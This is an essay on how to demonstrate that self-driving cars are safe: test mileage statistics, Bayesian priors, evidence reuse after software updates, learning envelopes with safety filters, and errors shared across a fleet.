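The percentage in a safety proof applies only while the proof's assumptions hold. If the real friction falls outside the uncertainty set on one trip in a thousand, a proof of 99.9999 per cent safety per trip supports a claim of only about 99.9 per cent, because it doesn't cover that one trip. A stronger proof would not help until engineers had corrected the set.

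### From violations to deaths

One violation in 100 ten-mile trips is one per 1,000 miles, or 100,000 per 100 million miles. US roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to the federal estimate in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.10 for all of 2025.

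The violation rate is about 98,000 times the death rate, but a violation does not always cause a crash. When a car drifts 10 centimetres over the line, the next lane is often empty. Most crashes also kill nobody. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives rates for human drivers of 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 174 reported crashes for each death.

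To match those drivers on reported crashes, a car with one violation per 1,000 miles could have at most one violation in about 530 end in a crash, even if it had no other crashes. Engineers could estimate the real fraction from simulations and near misses. They would need a separate estimate for bad weather, because violations are likely to cluster in rain and snow, when other drivers also need more room to avoid a crash.

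### How many miles a test needs

Suppose dangerous events happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $r$, a test has to be long enough for this probability to fall to 5 per cent, which gives

$n = \dfrac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \dfrac{3}{r}$

Self-driving cars would have to cover 294 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the latest US rate. The report by Kalra and Paddock is the first well-known statement of this calculation for self-driving cars. Using the 2013 death rate, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about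 96 deaths. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show that such cars are safe enough, and called for other methods and for regulation that can adapt.

Later calculations have mostly changed the target or the starting point. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a target of half the human death rate, applies a safety factor of two and calculates that 844 million miles of driving are required.

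Counting crashes instead of deaths makes the test far shorter. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough. Thomas replied that the cars must also meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. This caveat matters a great deal for grip. If one mile in a thousand is icy, 294 million miles include only 294,000 icy ones. Even if the cars never crashed on those miles, the test would show only that their crash rate on ice is below about 1,000 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human average on all roads.

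Engineers also know something about a car before its first test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, include this knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets a strict goal, here a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of death rates that fits this statement. If nobody dies during the test, the required distance is about

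$n = \dfrac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\dfrac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$

where $p$ is the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ is the goal. With RAND's death rate, the formula gives:

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

In the last row, the assessor already had the confidence that the test was meant to provide. The reduction in testing therefore has to come from good evidence for θ. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest getting this evidence from a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and can be verified by conventional means.

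Fleets have also grown since 2016. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's own figures of 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. At that pace of at least 15 million miles a month, a fleet could cover 294 million miles in less than 20 months. Outsiders can't make this calculation for most other companies. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, notes that these companies publish few or no mileage figures and that no national rule requires them to.

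With fleets this large, the bigger obstacle is that the software changes before the test ends. The crash data in the same paper cover less than a year but span three software versions. If a version is used for six weeks, the fleet drives about 21 million miles with it, which is only enough to show a death rate below 14 per 100 million miles, 14 times the present US rate.

### When the software changes after the test

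According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the software version the claim covers. Statistical models of reliability growth can add confidence in a new version, but each version still needs some driving on the road. If a car retrained its policy every night, its count of test miles would restart each morning. A day's driving of 200 miles without a violation shows only that violations are rarer than one in 67 miles.

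Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful if little has changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it still counts when the conditions change but the car stays the same. In their example, a car that has driven in a city in winter now drives there in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because the share of adverse situations falls from 14 to 9 per cent. On that basis, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones, and each further winter situation adds less.

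For grip, the difficult change is from summer to winter, because nobody could claim that winter is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. To use the method after an update, an assessor would need a reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the car learns as it drives, the assessor would need such a reason after every update.

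### Frozen releases or a fixed envelope

One answer is to approve only frozen releases, which the manufacturer tests and the car may not alter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* comes closest to this position among the works here, and Waymo's published practice fits it. As Waymo's recalls showed, engineers can pool records from every car running a release, but a correction takes weeks. After a crash, they can rerun exactly the program that was driving. However, the car cannot adapt its driving to anything the engineers did not anticipate.

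The alternative is to approve an envelope within which the car may learn freely. It might consist of a range for μ, a rule that turns each uncertainty set within that range into a maximum speed, and a filter that enforces the rule. Beaudoin and Boulet (2021), in *Structured learning of safety guarantees for the control of uncertain dynamical systems*, give this position its clearest technical basis. They argue that learning preserves a safety guarantee only under three conditions:

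1. The safety check allows for a range of possible dynamics, not just the best estimate.
2. That range is wide at the start.
3. The car narrows it only when its data adequately represent what may happen later.

The best argument for an envelope is that evidence about it stays valid when the learner changes. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) add that engineers can often adjust a proof after a small change to the controller but would have to repeat road tests. The paper treats it as an open question whether every software update needs full retesting.

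A new learner can change how often the filter must intervene and in what situations, so Zhao, Robu and colleagues accept constant overall reliability only as a first approximation. Suppose a filter fails once in 10,000 interventions and the learner needs one intervention every 1,000 miles. The filter then fails 10 times per 100 million miles. If the learner starts to drive more aggressively and needs an intervention every 100 miles, the same filter fails 100 times over that distance. A learner that needs fewer interventions could also cause more failures if those interventions come in harder situations.

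The two positions hardly differ for parameter learning, since a frozen program can contain a friction estimator. An envelope is acceptable for policy learning only if the filter can handle any policy, or if the approval also limits how often the filter may need to correct the policy.

### A safety case for the envelope

The manufacturer first has to justify the uncertainty set. Good evidence would be braking tests with new and worn tyres on many surfaces, including surfaces that the engineers did not use when they chose the range. If the engineers tested 3,000 independently chosen stretches of road and found no value outside the set, the $3/r$ rule would show that fewer than one stretch in 1,000 has a value outside it. A sample taken in summer would not support this conclusion for winter.

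The car also needs a starting controller that is safe for every value in the set. Beaudoin and Boulet simulated a truck that had to move 3.7 metres sideways into the next lane without going beyond 3.85 metres. A filter based on average vehicle properties kept the average truck within the limit, but not one with a lighter load and softer tyres. A filter that allowed for the whole range kept all three simulated trucks within the limit, though it could delay the lane change. Convincing evidence would be a proof for the whole range and track tests at its extremes with learning off.

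The filter has to be independent of the learner. If it takes its friction value from the network that proposes the speed, or relies on the same faulty sensors, one error can corrupt both the proposed speed and the check on it. A demanding test would replace the learner with a program that tries to crash the car, on every kind of surface in the set. If the filter still keeps the car within its limits, that is some evidence of how it would handle policies that nobody has trained yet. Months of ordinary driving with today's policy can't provide that evidence.

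Some assumptions will fail, and the car has to detect this in time. The manufacturer would have to show how long the car takes to raise an alarm after conditions change, in gentle driving as well as in swerves. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second has 10 metres to spare, detection and response must together take no more than half a second. Detectors based on tyre forces cannot meet such a deadline in gentle driving, so the manufacturer would also have to show that the car slows down beforehand wherever there could be ice.

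The safety case also has to limit what each update may change. In their other simulation, Beaudoin and Boulet had one truck follow another as closely as was safe. The following truck's mass was known only to be between 4,500 and 8,500 kilograms, so at first it needed a gap of about 80 metres. From 25 seconds of data, its program estimated the mass at 5,026 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 57 kilograms. The true mass was 5,000 kilograms, and the narrower range let the truck follow much more closely. The program could not estimate air and rolling resistance well enough from the same data, so it left those ranges unchanged.

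Beaudoin and Boulet did not let the truck learn how hard the vehicle in front might brake. The recording contained no emergency stop, so a range fitted to it would have excluded the hard braking that the gap was meant to allow for. For the same reason, a car that has not yet met ice on a road should not learn the lowest friction coefficient μ there from its own data. A manufacturer should be able to produce a list of quantities that the car may never learn, and examples of data that its update rule has rejected.

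After a crash, investigators need to know what the car had learned at that moment. The car's log has to contain the estimates and their ranges, the version of the policy, the sensor data and every correction the filter made. To show that the log is complete, engineers could replay randomly chosen trips from it and check that the program issues the same commands.

The car must also be able to undo a bad update, possibly in the middle of a bend. On snow, it should return to the starting controller and the original wide range of friction and wind values, because yesterday's version may have learned on asphalt. The starting controller may be designed for a gap of 50 metres when the learner has left only 20. Rollback tests must therefore run at speed and begin from states that the starting controller would never enter by itself.

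Trials would then expand in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which bases each stage on a cautious estimate of the chance of driving without failure for a limited period ahead. A simple version uses the $3/r$ rule. After $n$ miles without a violation, the violation rate is below $3/n$ per mile with 95 per cent confidence, so the next $m$ miles should bring at most $3m/n$ violations on average.

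If each stage adds a tenth to the total distance, that limit is 0.3 violations per stage, and it takes 60 stages to get from 1 million to 294 million miles. If each stage doubles the total, nine stages are enough, but the limit is 3 violations per stage. A change to the filter or the envelope would restart the count. Supporters of frozen releases would also restart it whenever the learner changed, so a car that learns every day would never leave the first stage.

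### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Cars that share updates can share an error. Suppose a nightly update has a one in 1,000 chance of making a car overestimate its grip on wet roads, and engineers correct the fault after a day. If 1,000 cars learn separately, an average of one car has the fault each day. If they all install the same update, the whole fleet has the fault on an average of one day in 1,000, perhaps in the same rainstorm, and no car has it on the other days. The average number of faulty cars is the same, but a 100-day trial of the fleet that shares updates has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no fault.

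The $3/r$ rule assumes independent events, so it is too optimistic for such a fleet. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem using a fleet of automated cars as an example. An assessor needs more additional testing to reach the same confidence after consecutive failures than after isolated ones.

An estimate that is correct for one vehicle can be wrong for another. Beaudoin and Boulet gave a truck with soft tyres the values learned from a truck with tyres more than twice as stiff, and the safety guarantee no longer held. They were considering a single truck that is unloaded at a stop, and proposed returning to the original wide ranges after every stop. The same danger arises when one car sends its estimate to another with different tyres.

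Keeping the cars separate would prevent shared errors but leave too little evidence about each car. Driving 200,000 miles without a crash shows only that a car's crash rate is below 1,500 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate in RAND's figures. The driving record of a car that learns alone could therefore never be long enough to show that it crashes as rarely as people do. The evidence has to come from many cars with something in common. With an approved envelope, the cars could share the filter while each keeps its own estimates of grip and load.

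Where cars share a learned policy, the manufacturer can send each update to a few of them first. Ten cars that each drive 200 miles a day need 15 days to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that causes one violation per 10,000 miles. A trial in July would miss a fault that appears only on ice, so the rest of the fleet would have to keep the old policy for icy roads until the first cars had driven enough miles on ice.

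A car could lower its permitted speed as soon as another car reports ice, but raise it after a report of good grip only once its own data confirmed the report. One car's error could then not make the others drive too fast. It could still slow a whole city's fleet on dry roads, where drivers behind would not expect it.
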